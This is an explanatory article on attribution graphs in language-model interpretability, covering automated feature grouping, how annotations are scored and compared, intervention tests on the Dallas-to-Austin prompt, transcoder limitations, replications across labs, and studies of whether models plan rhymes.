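The instructions cover many choices that a human annotator might make without recording them. A feature that represents Texas can't share a group with one that makes the model more likely to output "Texas", which belongs under "say Texas". Neighbouring southern states may share a group on the Dallas prompt, but Texas has its own. Grammar features normally stay ungrouped. The people who annotated the published Dallas graph evidently followed a different rule, because one of their five groups is "preposition followed by place name".

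Patel and colleagues compared their method with human annotations of 15 other graphs from the circuit-tracer library. The two often found the same main step but drew different boxes around it:

| Prompt | Human groups | Language model's groups |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport, in Spanish | A basketball group | A basketball group, and a separate one for Spanish-language context |
| Michael Jordan's sport, in French | A basketball group | A basketball group, and a competing "say football" group |
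| The season after spring | A broad group for seasons and times of year | "Say summer" |
| "Mexico:Spanish :: US:" | A few broad groups | Separate groups for countries, nationalities and languages |

The seasons example matters most for the causal explanation. The human diagram shows that the model represented seasons in general, but the other diagram suggests that it had already selected summer.

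They then wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. The method produced a group for the correct state or country for 97 of the prompts. It missed relevant features for two of the others, and for the third, the pruned graph contained no relevant features. As a causal check, they changed the features in these groups. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it.

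GPT-5 mini's background knowledge may partly explain the 97. The model was given each prompt, could easily infer that Birmingham is in Alabama, and had instructions to preserve intermediate reasoning steps. But the instructions also required it to take group names from the feature descriptions, and the interventions would probably have failed if the labels had been guesses.

### ADAG: sorting by causes and effects

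Arora and colleagues don't start from descriptions. Their system, ADAG, gives each node an attribution profile made up of two lists of numbers. One list shows how much each token in the prompt contributed to the node's activation, and the other shows how much the node contributed to each likely next token. In their experiments the nodes are individual neurons in a model's MLP layers, mainly those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. ADAG then takes four steps:

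1. For each pair of neurons, it measures how similar their input lists are (a) and how similar their output lists are (b), counting negative similarities as zero.
2. It combines the two as s = 2ab / (a + b), and averages s over the prompts on which both neurons appear.
3. It uses spectral clustering, which cuts a network of similarities where the links are weak, to divide the neurons into a number of groups that the researcher has chosen.
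4. One language model proposes descriptions of each group. Another predicts the group's profile from each description alone, and ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values.

Suppose two neurons both respond strongly to "Dallas", so a is 0.9. If they promote similar tokens and b is 0.6, then s is 0.72. If one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, b is negative and s is 0. An annotator who looked only at the passages that activate this second pair might well put both neurons in a "Dallas" group, even though they have opposite effects on the answer. When Arora and colleagues divided the neurons into 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with about 10% of pairs under a standard clustering method.

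For the causal check, they set each group to zero on the Dallas prompt, where the model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%:

| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "Capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "Not [southern capitals]" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

These results fit the labels, but most of the 64 groups had little effect on their own, so the test gives little evidence about whether those groups' labels are right. The researchers also chose the number 64, and a smaller number would have given broader groups of the same neurons.

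### Probe prompting: sorting by behaviour on new prompts

A feature's activity on one prompt can be ambiguous. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, therefore test each feature on several related prompts:

1. A language model lists the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probe prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
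2. A program records where each feature is most active on each probe.
3. Fixed rules give the feature one of four roles. It may detect one particular word, respond to a family of related words, respond diffusely to a relationship, or promote a word that is about to appear.
4. The program names the feature after the relevant word and merges features that have the same role and name. It leaves out features whose role or name varies too much between probes.

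On the probes, feature 74108 in layer 20 is active on "is", "the" and "as", and most strongly on a "the" just before "capital", so the program labels it "Say (capital)". In the Dallas prompt the feature is active on "is", which on its own might suggest that it detects that word.

Birardi and Paulo check their labels by swapping entities. On a prompt about Fort Wayne, for instance, they suppress features labelled as belonging to Indiana and amplify those for Minnesota, to see whether the model switches from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. They compare this with random features from the same layers, and with influential features chosen without regard to their labels:

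| Prompts about | Labelled groups | Random features | Influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The large differences are good evidence that the labels pick out features with the right kind of effect. However, the percentages don't show how many labels are correct, because the researchers counted the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair and searched for a strength that worked. When they changed the city, state and capital groups together at a fixed strength, swaps between states succeeded only 31% of the time. They also made several attempts with the random features and searched over strengths, so the searching alone can't explain the differences.

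### What a detection score measures

Patel and colleagues also score the groups with two tests. In both, a language model first summarizes the descriptions of a group's features in one description for the whole group. In feature detection, a judge (another language model call) uses that description to pick which of ten feature descriptions belongs to the group. In text detection, the judge has to pick which five of ten passages activate features in the group. The wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same graph.

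| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 |
| Language model, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 |
| Language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | n/a |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | n/a |

The language model's lead over people on feature detection is hard to interpret because the model formed its groups by sorting written descriptions, and the judge in this test also matches written descriptions. Human annotators can also use a feature's connections and its place in the prompt, but neither counts toward the score here. On text detection, where the judge sees the passages themselves, the top-50 groups and the human groups score the same.

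The wrong options may also put human annotators at a disadvantage. If an annotator groups three Texas features and leaves out a fourth, the fourth can appear as a wrong option even though it fits the description. A method that groups nearly every relevant feature leaves fewer such options, which may be why the score rises to 93.4% when the language model sorts the whole graph. The choice of judge seems to matter less, since people also scored lower than the full method on feature detection with two other models as judges.

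Neither test uses the human annotators' labels, because a language model writes a new description for every group. The scores therefore show whether someone can describe a group well enough to pick out its members, but not whether a second annotator would have formed the same group or whether the group has the role in the computation that the diagram gives it.

Groups of features can score well on detection tests even when their names don't explain how a model adds. Earlier research found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact final digit and one for the rough size of the answer. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts, and a language model then classified the 1,885 group names. Only 12 named any arithmetic mechanism. Most of the rest were names like "plus sign" or "digit tokens", or described the output of some number. Yet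 on 20 of the resulting graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. A judge can easily recognise a plus-sign feature from a label that doesn't explain the addition.

Arora and colleagues come closer to comparing two people's labels, because they had an expert and a language model describe the same eight hand-made groups from the same information. They scored each description by how well a simulator could use it to predict the group's profile. For what activates the groups, the expert's descriptions averaged 0.78 and the language model's 0.77. For what the groups promote, the averages were 0.65 and 0.81. But the language model's descriptions were the best of 20 candidates on this same score. The score also measures how useful a description is, so two descriptions with different meanings can score equally well.

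### Agreement between people

None of these papers reports how often two people who annotate the same graph separately draw the same groups. The adjusted Rand index would be a suitable measure. It counts pairs of features that both annotators put together, and corrects for the number they would share by chance:

agreement = (t − e) / (m − e)

Here t is the number of pairs that both annotators group together, e is the number expected by chance, and m is the average number of pairs that each annotator groups. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

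Suppose a graph has eight features: four for Texas, two for neighbouring states and two that promote capital cities. Anna sorts them into these three groups, which puts 8 of the 28 possible pairs together. Ben merges Texas with its neighbours, which puts 16 pairs together, including all of Anna's. Then t is 8, e is 8 × 16 / 28, or about 4.6, and m is 12, so agreement is about 0.46. This is a modest score for two people who differ only in how finely they sort. The index also doesn't compare labels, so a study would have to do that separately, perhaps by asking what each label implies about an intervention.

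Birardi and Paulo do use this index, but to compare their rules with clustering algorithms. On about 8,000 features, the four roles scored 0.51 against a standard division into four clusters and 0.62 against a division into about ten. By three statistical criteria, the best number of clusters was between 8 and 13. Birardi and Paulo conclude that their roles are a deliberately coarse version of a finer structure. Another annotator could therefore reasonably draw more distinctions.

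They also compare a human and an automatic annotation of the Dallas prompt. The human one is the published link, which has 22 feature nodes. Their program put 458 features into eight groups. They used each annotation to try to redirect the model to "Austin" on prompts about the other 49 states:

| Features amplified | States redirected to "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 |
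| Human groups with the labels shuffled | 0 of 49 |
| The 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 |

The labels matter because the program uses them to decide which features to amplify. With the same 22 features but shuffled labels, it never succeeded.

Very different annotations can evidently pass the same causal test, so the similar totals for the human and automatic groups don't show that the two annotations agree. The human groups needed an average of 4 amplified features per attempt, while the automatic ones needed 97. Only the human groups worked for Missouri, and only the automatic ones worked for Colorado. The two annotations may not even group the same nodes, since the human link almost certainly used different transcoders.

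### Automated annotation as a record

Automated annotations are in some ways easier to check than human ones. Patel and colleagues publish their full instructions, code and data, so a reader who objects to the rule about grammar can delete it and run the method again. With probe prompting, a reader can trace each feature's role to the threshold that determined it. Birardi and Paulo found that moving any one main threshold by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features.

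A language model may group the same descriptions differently on a second run, and its provider may later change or withdraw it. Annotating a small graph ten times would cost about 50 cents and would show which groups keep appearing. These groups could still be wrong, since the model might make the same mistake every time.

Automation can also record the graphs that didn't lead anywhere, so readers can see how many graphs the reported findings came from. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 sentence openings from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting each one was, reviewed ten themselves, and found two worth presenting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and its graph contained groups for rivers although the prompt didn't mention water.

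The information the method uses limits what the rerun can show. Patel and colleagues' method does not use the connections between features, their layers, or their positions in the prompt. This may be partly why it missed the two addition paths, because features on separate paths can have similar descriptions. The results also depend on the choice of nodes. When Patel and colleagues applied the method to raw neurons, it placed only 22% of them in groups, compared with 60% of transcoder features, and the "Vermont" group disappeared on a prompt about Burlington.

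A researcher could have a program group the features first, then correct the groups by hand using the connections and positions that the program ignored. If she saved both versions, a colleague could see which groups she had merged, split or renamed, and ask her about those changes.

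## Testing a mechanism claimed from someone else's graph

Suppose a colleague receives the link to the Dallas graph, along with the claim that Gemma 2 computes "Texas" as an intermediate step in producing "Austin". He can check the claim in seven ways, listed here roughly in order of how much he would learn from a success.

| Check | What he does | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen | Opens the link and looks for the same groups | The record is incomplete or has changed |
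| Regenerate | Runs the same prompt through the same model and transcoder | The researcher left out a setting or software version |
| Vary pruning and grouping | Keeps more or fewer nodes; splits or merges groups | The mechanism depends on how she simplified the graph |
| Intervene | Suppresses or amplifies a group | The label is wrong, the group is incomplete, or another route makes up for it |
| Change the prompt | Rewords the question; asks about other cities | The mechanism belongs to one sentence or one fact |
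| Change the transcoder or method | Uses other features, or the model's own neurons | The transcoder may have created part of the mechanism |
| Change the model | Repeats the study on a different model | The mechanism isn't general |

The first four checks keep the original model, prompt and transcoder, so passing them would reproduce the finding, while passing the last three would replicate it. The order of the checks doesn't determine how much a failure counts against the claim. If Llama never represents "Texas" on this prompt, Gemma may still do so, but a failed intervention on Gemma is direct evidence against the claim. The colleague should write down which results would change his mind before he runs the checks.

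The third check is worth doing even if it seems like a matter of presentation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that small changes to the input data or settings can produce very different circuits. They studied automated searches for a model's important components, not hand-labelled graphs, and they want researchers to routinely report how stable their circuits are. The colleague could regenerate the Dallas graph at several pruning thresholds and note which of the five groups remain every time.

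### The Dallas interventions

Lin demonstrated three interventions on the Dallas prompt when Neuronpedia added steering to its graph page:

| Intervention | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "Texas" group | Albany |
| Suppress the "capital" group | Texas |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

These are the errors one would expect from the diagram. The model still names a state capital when "Texas" is suppressed, but it names New York's, and when "capital" is suppressed it names the right state but not its capital. Damage to random parts of the model would be unlikely to produce such orderly mistakes. Lin considers the two results strong evidence for the proposed circuit but not proof.

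The California result suggests that the model looks up the capital of whichever state is active. However, Lin advises users to pick a feature from the later layers, and a late California feature might promote "Sacramento" without the lookup. The colleague could test this by adding the California feature while suppressing "capital". If the answer depends on the lookup, the model should output "California".

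### A second route to the same answer

In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a Gemma 2 graph for a reworded prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The graph contains the "Texas" step, but also paths that go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", which Lin's interventions can't rule out.

An example with invented scores shows why. Suppose the model picks the answer with the highest score. General "capital" features add 3 points to every capital. Austin gets 5 more from the route through "Texas" and 2 more from the shortcut.

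| "Texas" group | Austin's score | Albany's score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 | 3 | Austin |
| Set to zero | 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 | 3 | Austin |
| Steered to the opposite value | 3 − 5 + 2 = 0 | 3 | Albany (or another capital) |

The shortcut contributes 2 points in every row, including the one where Austin loses. Steering a group to a negative value, as Lin did, pushes against the answer and can outweigh a second route. Setting the group to zero reveals the shortcut, because Austin keeps a lead of 2 points. In the ADAG experiment on Llama, "Austin" likewise remained the most likely answer when the "Dallas Texas" group was set to zero. A second route would explain that, but so would Texas neurons left out of the group.

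Researchers can measure what is left over. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two standard measures, where m is the right answer's lead over an alternative:

faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Removing a node here means replacing its activity with its average over a dataset. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (This completeness is unrelated to the graph score of the same name.) In the example, Austin's full lead is 7 points. The "capital" and "Texas" features alone give a lead of 5, so faithfulness is 5/7, or 0.71. Removing them leaves a lead of 2, so completeness is 2/7, or 0.29, which is the shortcut's share. Real contributions rarely add up this neatly, because later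 layers may respond to the removal.

A graph's edge weights are a poor substitute for running the intervention. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested how well graphs predict the effects of interventions on small models. The graphs were built with sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders and break a layer's activity into sparse features. In the type Li studied, only a fixed number of top-scoring features can be active at once. An ordinary attribution graph assumes that the same features stay active after an intervention, but setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of autoencoders. On the main pair, the graph's median error was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is exact and predicting no change scores 1.

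Letting the set of active features change reduced the error to 0.12. But on a grammar task, the improved graph was worse at predicting the change in the model's output. If an intervention on the Dallas graph has a much larger or smaller effect than expected from the edges, this alone doesn't show that the groups are wrong.

### Other prompts

One graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers, so a general claim needs to be checked on other prompts. Patel and colleagues' 100 prompts about other states and countries already supply part of this check for the Dallas mechanism. Rewording the question is a separate test, and it can fail even if the claimed mechanism is correct for the original wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that prompts written to different templates tend to activate different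 circuits, even for the same task. If the graph for a reworded question lacks "Texas", Gemma might therefore have two ways of answering.

The colleague also shouldn't expect two graphs to match node by node. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares graphs for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment across 100 prompts each. The graphs shared a core but differed outside it. The features that best predicted how strongly the model represented a concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. A random feature is a weak baseline, since most features are inactive on any given prompt, but the result suggests comparing the few groups that the explanation depends on and ignoring the rest.

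### Another transcoder

A transcoder only approximates the model. When cross-layer transcoders replace all of a model's MLP layers, the top prediction matches the original model's on only about half of prompts, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). In an attribution graph, error nodes add back the difference between the transcoders' output and that of the MLP layers.

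Even a transcoder that reproduces every output may compute them by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, demonstrates this with a tiny hand-built network. The network takes four inputs and computes whether exactly one of the first two is true and exactly one of the last two is true. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced its outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so a graph made with that transcoder would show one step instead of the network's two.

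According to the study's online write-up, training encourages this because the penalty discourages active features, but letting an already active feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty. Early features therefore tend to take over work that the model does later. In a cross-layer transcoder's graphs of Gemma 2, nearly all of the contributions to the answer came from the first two layers, while in a per-layer transcoder's graphs the contributions built up steadily with depth. One reader objected that a single layer could compute the toy function anyway, so the missing step might not matter. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to learn how the original model solved the task.

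In a graph made with a cross-layer transcoder, the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" may be a real shortcut, or it may be a route through "Texas" with the middle step missing. The colleague could regenerate the graph with both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders, since both exist for Gemma 2. If the edge shrinks with the per-layer set, the cross-layer transcoder probably created some of it.

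Retraining the same kind of transcoder from a different random start also changes the features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that some transcoder features closely match single neurons in the model. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, around 94% of these neuron-like features had a close match in a second training run. I calculate from the paper's counts that only about 9% of the other features did. A mechanism that depends on these other features may be real, but the colleague is unlikely to find the same features and would have to look for ones that behave alike.

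Two transcoders can also give the same misleading result. Earlier research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs of addition don't recover this structure. The graphs show many separate features for particular combinations of inputs, because transcoder training rewards preserving information but not its geometry. A second transcoder trained in the same way would probably break up the helix too, so the colleague would need a different method to detect it.

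### Replications by other laboratories

In 2025, researchers at several organisations rebuilt Anthropic's attribution method. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote circuit-tracer, the research group EleutherAI released a separate library called Attribute, and the company Goodfire built its own internal version. Lindsey and colleagues report that these efforts reproduced many of the original findings, along with some uninterpretable parts and missing pieces. For example, Llama 3.2 1B has features that track where a clause ends, which it uses to interpret fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may or may not begin a new clause. Changing these features changes how the model continues the sentence.

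The replications were not fully independent. Anthropic's researchers spent considerable time helping other groups implement the method, and the groups published their results together. This collaboration makes coding errors less likely but does little to expose an assumption that all the groups share. Most of the models were also small, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that the mechanisms found in them are often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the original study examined.

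### A mechanism that was already known

Researchers can judge a method more easily on a task whose mechanism they already know. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model GPT-2 Small should complete with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two colleagues traced this ability to MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

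Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and made a graph for this one prompt. For each of the ten most likely answers, the researchers took the 16 features with the strongest connections. They then varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature promoted each possible answer:

contribution to year z = a(d₁ + d₂ + …) · u(z)

Here a is the feature's activation, the d's are the directions it writes to in successive layers, and u(z) is the direction that makes the model output z.

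| Matched the earlier account | Differed from it |
|---|---|
| The graph led from the "11" to the final position, mostly through later layers | One top feature favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790 |
| The strongest features promoted large numbers and suppressed small ones | Some features worked only in a narrow range, and one only when the starting year was 11 |
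| Many features were most active just before larger numbers in ordinary text | One influential feature promoted small numbers, and others promoted even numbers or multiples of five |

Goodfire concludes that the transcoder found relevant structure without the earlier study's laborious experiments, but that the result was less clean. A reader with only the graph would probably have recognised that the model was comparing numbers, but might have described its method as a collection of special cases.

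Goodfire suggests that choosing features from one prompt may explain part of the difference, since the earlier study combined several prompts. A feature that works only for 11 will look important when the prompt contains 1711. The calculation also covers each feature separately and leaves out what later layers do with its output. Someone could test which account is closer to the truth by suppressing the features that work only for starting years around 11. If GPT-2 uses them, it should stop avoiding early years when the war starts in 1711 but still avoid them when it starts in 1741.

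### Neurons in place of transcoder features

The strictest test of the Dallas mechanism so far used a different model and a different method. Arora and colleagues traced the question through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the model's own MLP neurons, so no transcoder could have introduced the "Texas" step.

The researchers kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely answers, which left 257. From these they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers then multiplied each group's activity by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's answer as expected. When they suppressed "Texas",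 for instance, the model named capitals of other states.

The "state" group had no effect on the top answer. It may not do what its label implies, or it may be unnecessary because "capital" and "Dallas" already determine the answer. A diagram without the intervention results would have shown "state" as a step like any other.

Arora and colleagues also varied the strength of the most influential "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, which is much better evidence of a general step than one altered answer about Dallas.

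In the replication, the researchers knew the published categories when they selected 23 of 257 neurons by hand, so the match between the groups is less surprising than it looks. They also chose a steering strength for each group. The interventions are stronger evidence, because a neuron's effect on the answer doesn't depend on who labelled it. But tracing with neurons still freezes attention, a limitation this study shares with the graphs it was meant to check.

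### Do models plan their rhymes?

A claim from the same study of Claude 3.5 Haiku has gone through more tests. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the end of the first line, before the model wrote the second. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They concluded that the model chooses a rhyme in advance and writes towards it.

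In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompt to the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. They count a feature as planning only if it promotes a particular later word, and if suppressing it early changes the next word, changes something in between, and removes the later word.

Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature passed both tests. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model seems to have improvised. It did plan in some programming tasks. When writing code to sort a list by its second column, for instance, it wrote a comma because it was preparing to write the "1" that selects the column. When the researchers suppressed the "1", the model closed the bracket instead.

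This shows that Gemma can complete the rhyme without the mechanism claimed for Claude. However, the first test is for features that promote a whole word, so a model that planned only a sound, such as "-it", might fail it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested for rhyme sounds in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without using transcoders. To switch a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated the average difference in its activity between first lines with each ending, then added 1.5 times that difference at a single token near the end of the line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

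That result alone doesn't show planning. In most of the models, the change worked only at the last word of the first line, so it may just have altered the sound the model later used to choose a rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete the rest. If the second line had been leading up to its rhyme, the model should often produce the same rhyme again. All 23 models did so more often than chance. For example, when they steered Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight", "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", and the new wording makes "light" easy to guess.

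Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning:

1. Forward planning: an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later.
2. Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept.

The second condition excludes cases that might otherwise look like plans. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent "Austin" as soon as it processes "Texas", but it would write "is" next whether or not it did. For the same reason, being able to read a future word from the model's activity isn't enough to show planning, since a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable without planning.

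Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, first on short phrases. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Suppressing that model's "accountant" features made "an" less likely, which meets the second condition.

The results on couplets were mixed. The researchers suppressed the first line's rhyme sound and amplified another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the largest, so they met the first condition. To test the second, the researchers removed the final word from lines written with and without steering, and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme equally often in each case, so the lines written with steering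 did not lead into that rhyme any better. The researchers did find some features involved in planning a short phrase, such as one for "night" that becomes active before "in the night".

| Study | Models | Chooses a rhyme early? | Writes towards it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes, in a few examples |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | No | No |
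| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Yes | Yes, more than chance |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | Yes, in larger models | Not strongly |

The results in the last two rows conflict less than they appear to. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it finished the line, which may have hidden any small effect of the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering with it, so only the wording could help, but they tested only whether it helped more than chance. Both could be right if these models choose wording that makes a rhyme slightly more likely. Both studies also found that larger models plan more.

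*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could predict the rhyme word better from a model's activity at the end of the first line than from its activity partway through the second. The signal at the line break appeared only in larger models. These predictions suggest where to intervene, but by Hanna and Ameisen's standard they don't show that the model uses the information.

The original claim, that a model picks a rhyming word and builds a line around it, now looks too broad if applied to language models in general. Outsiders have still not tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

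### What outsiders cannot check

Maar and colleagues say that nobody can independently reproduce the Haiku findings, because the model is closed and the method is complex. Readers can reopen a published graph from a closed model and regroup its nodes. Regenerating the graph, and every check beyond that, requires the model's internal activity, which a company's public interface normally doesn't provide. Outsiders can send new prompts and look at the answers, but they can't tell from an answer such as "Austin" which route produced it.

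With open models, the main obstacles are cost and effort. Training a cross-layer transcoder for one modest model takes days on an expensive processor. Using existing transcoders costs much less. Hanna and Ameisen estimate that their experiments take about a day on a single high-end processor, though they recommend three terabytes of disk space. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and making graphs from them, which should help people repeat a finding with a different transcoder.

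Even with full access to the model, a colleague can't tell how many graphs a researcher passed over before she picked her example. People had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025. The colleague can avoid this problem by choosing his own prompts, listing them before he starts, and reporting every result. This is partly why Arora and colleagues' 50 questions and Maar and colleagues' 1,050 first lines are more convincing than a single example.

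The tools also influence which claims people can test. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes a search for areas other than rhyme where transcoder features could locate the point at which a model plans. The search found none, including in code and cooking, because the transcoders had no suitable groups of features there. The models may still plan in those areas. Rhymes probably get so much attention because poems are common enough in training data for the transcoders to have features for rhyming sounds.

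Some newer tools are meant to make replication routine. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced Interpretability Explorer, a public directory where people can list tools, papers and replications by topic. They also featured MechInterp-Replication, a project by Zach Goldfine that lets a coding agent repeat a published study on another model and submit the results for review. Its first example was a draft replication, in six open models, of Anthropic's research on emotion concepts.

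Such agents could make it practical to run the last check on the list, changing the model, for many claims. But at its launch the project produced data and written reports, and Lin and colleagues still hoped it would also generate code that others could rerun. Until it does, anyone who doubts an agent's replication has to reconstruct what the agent did, as they would with a person's.
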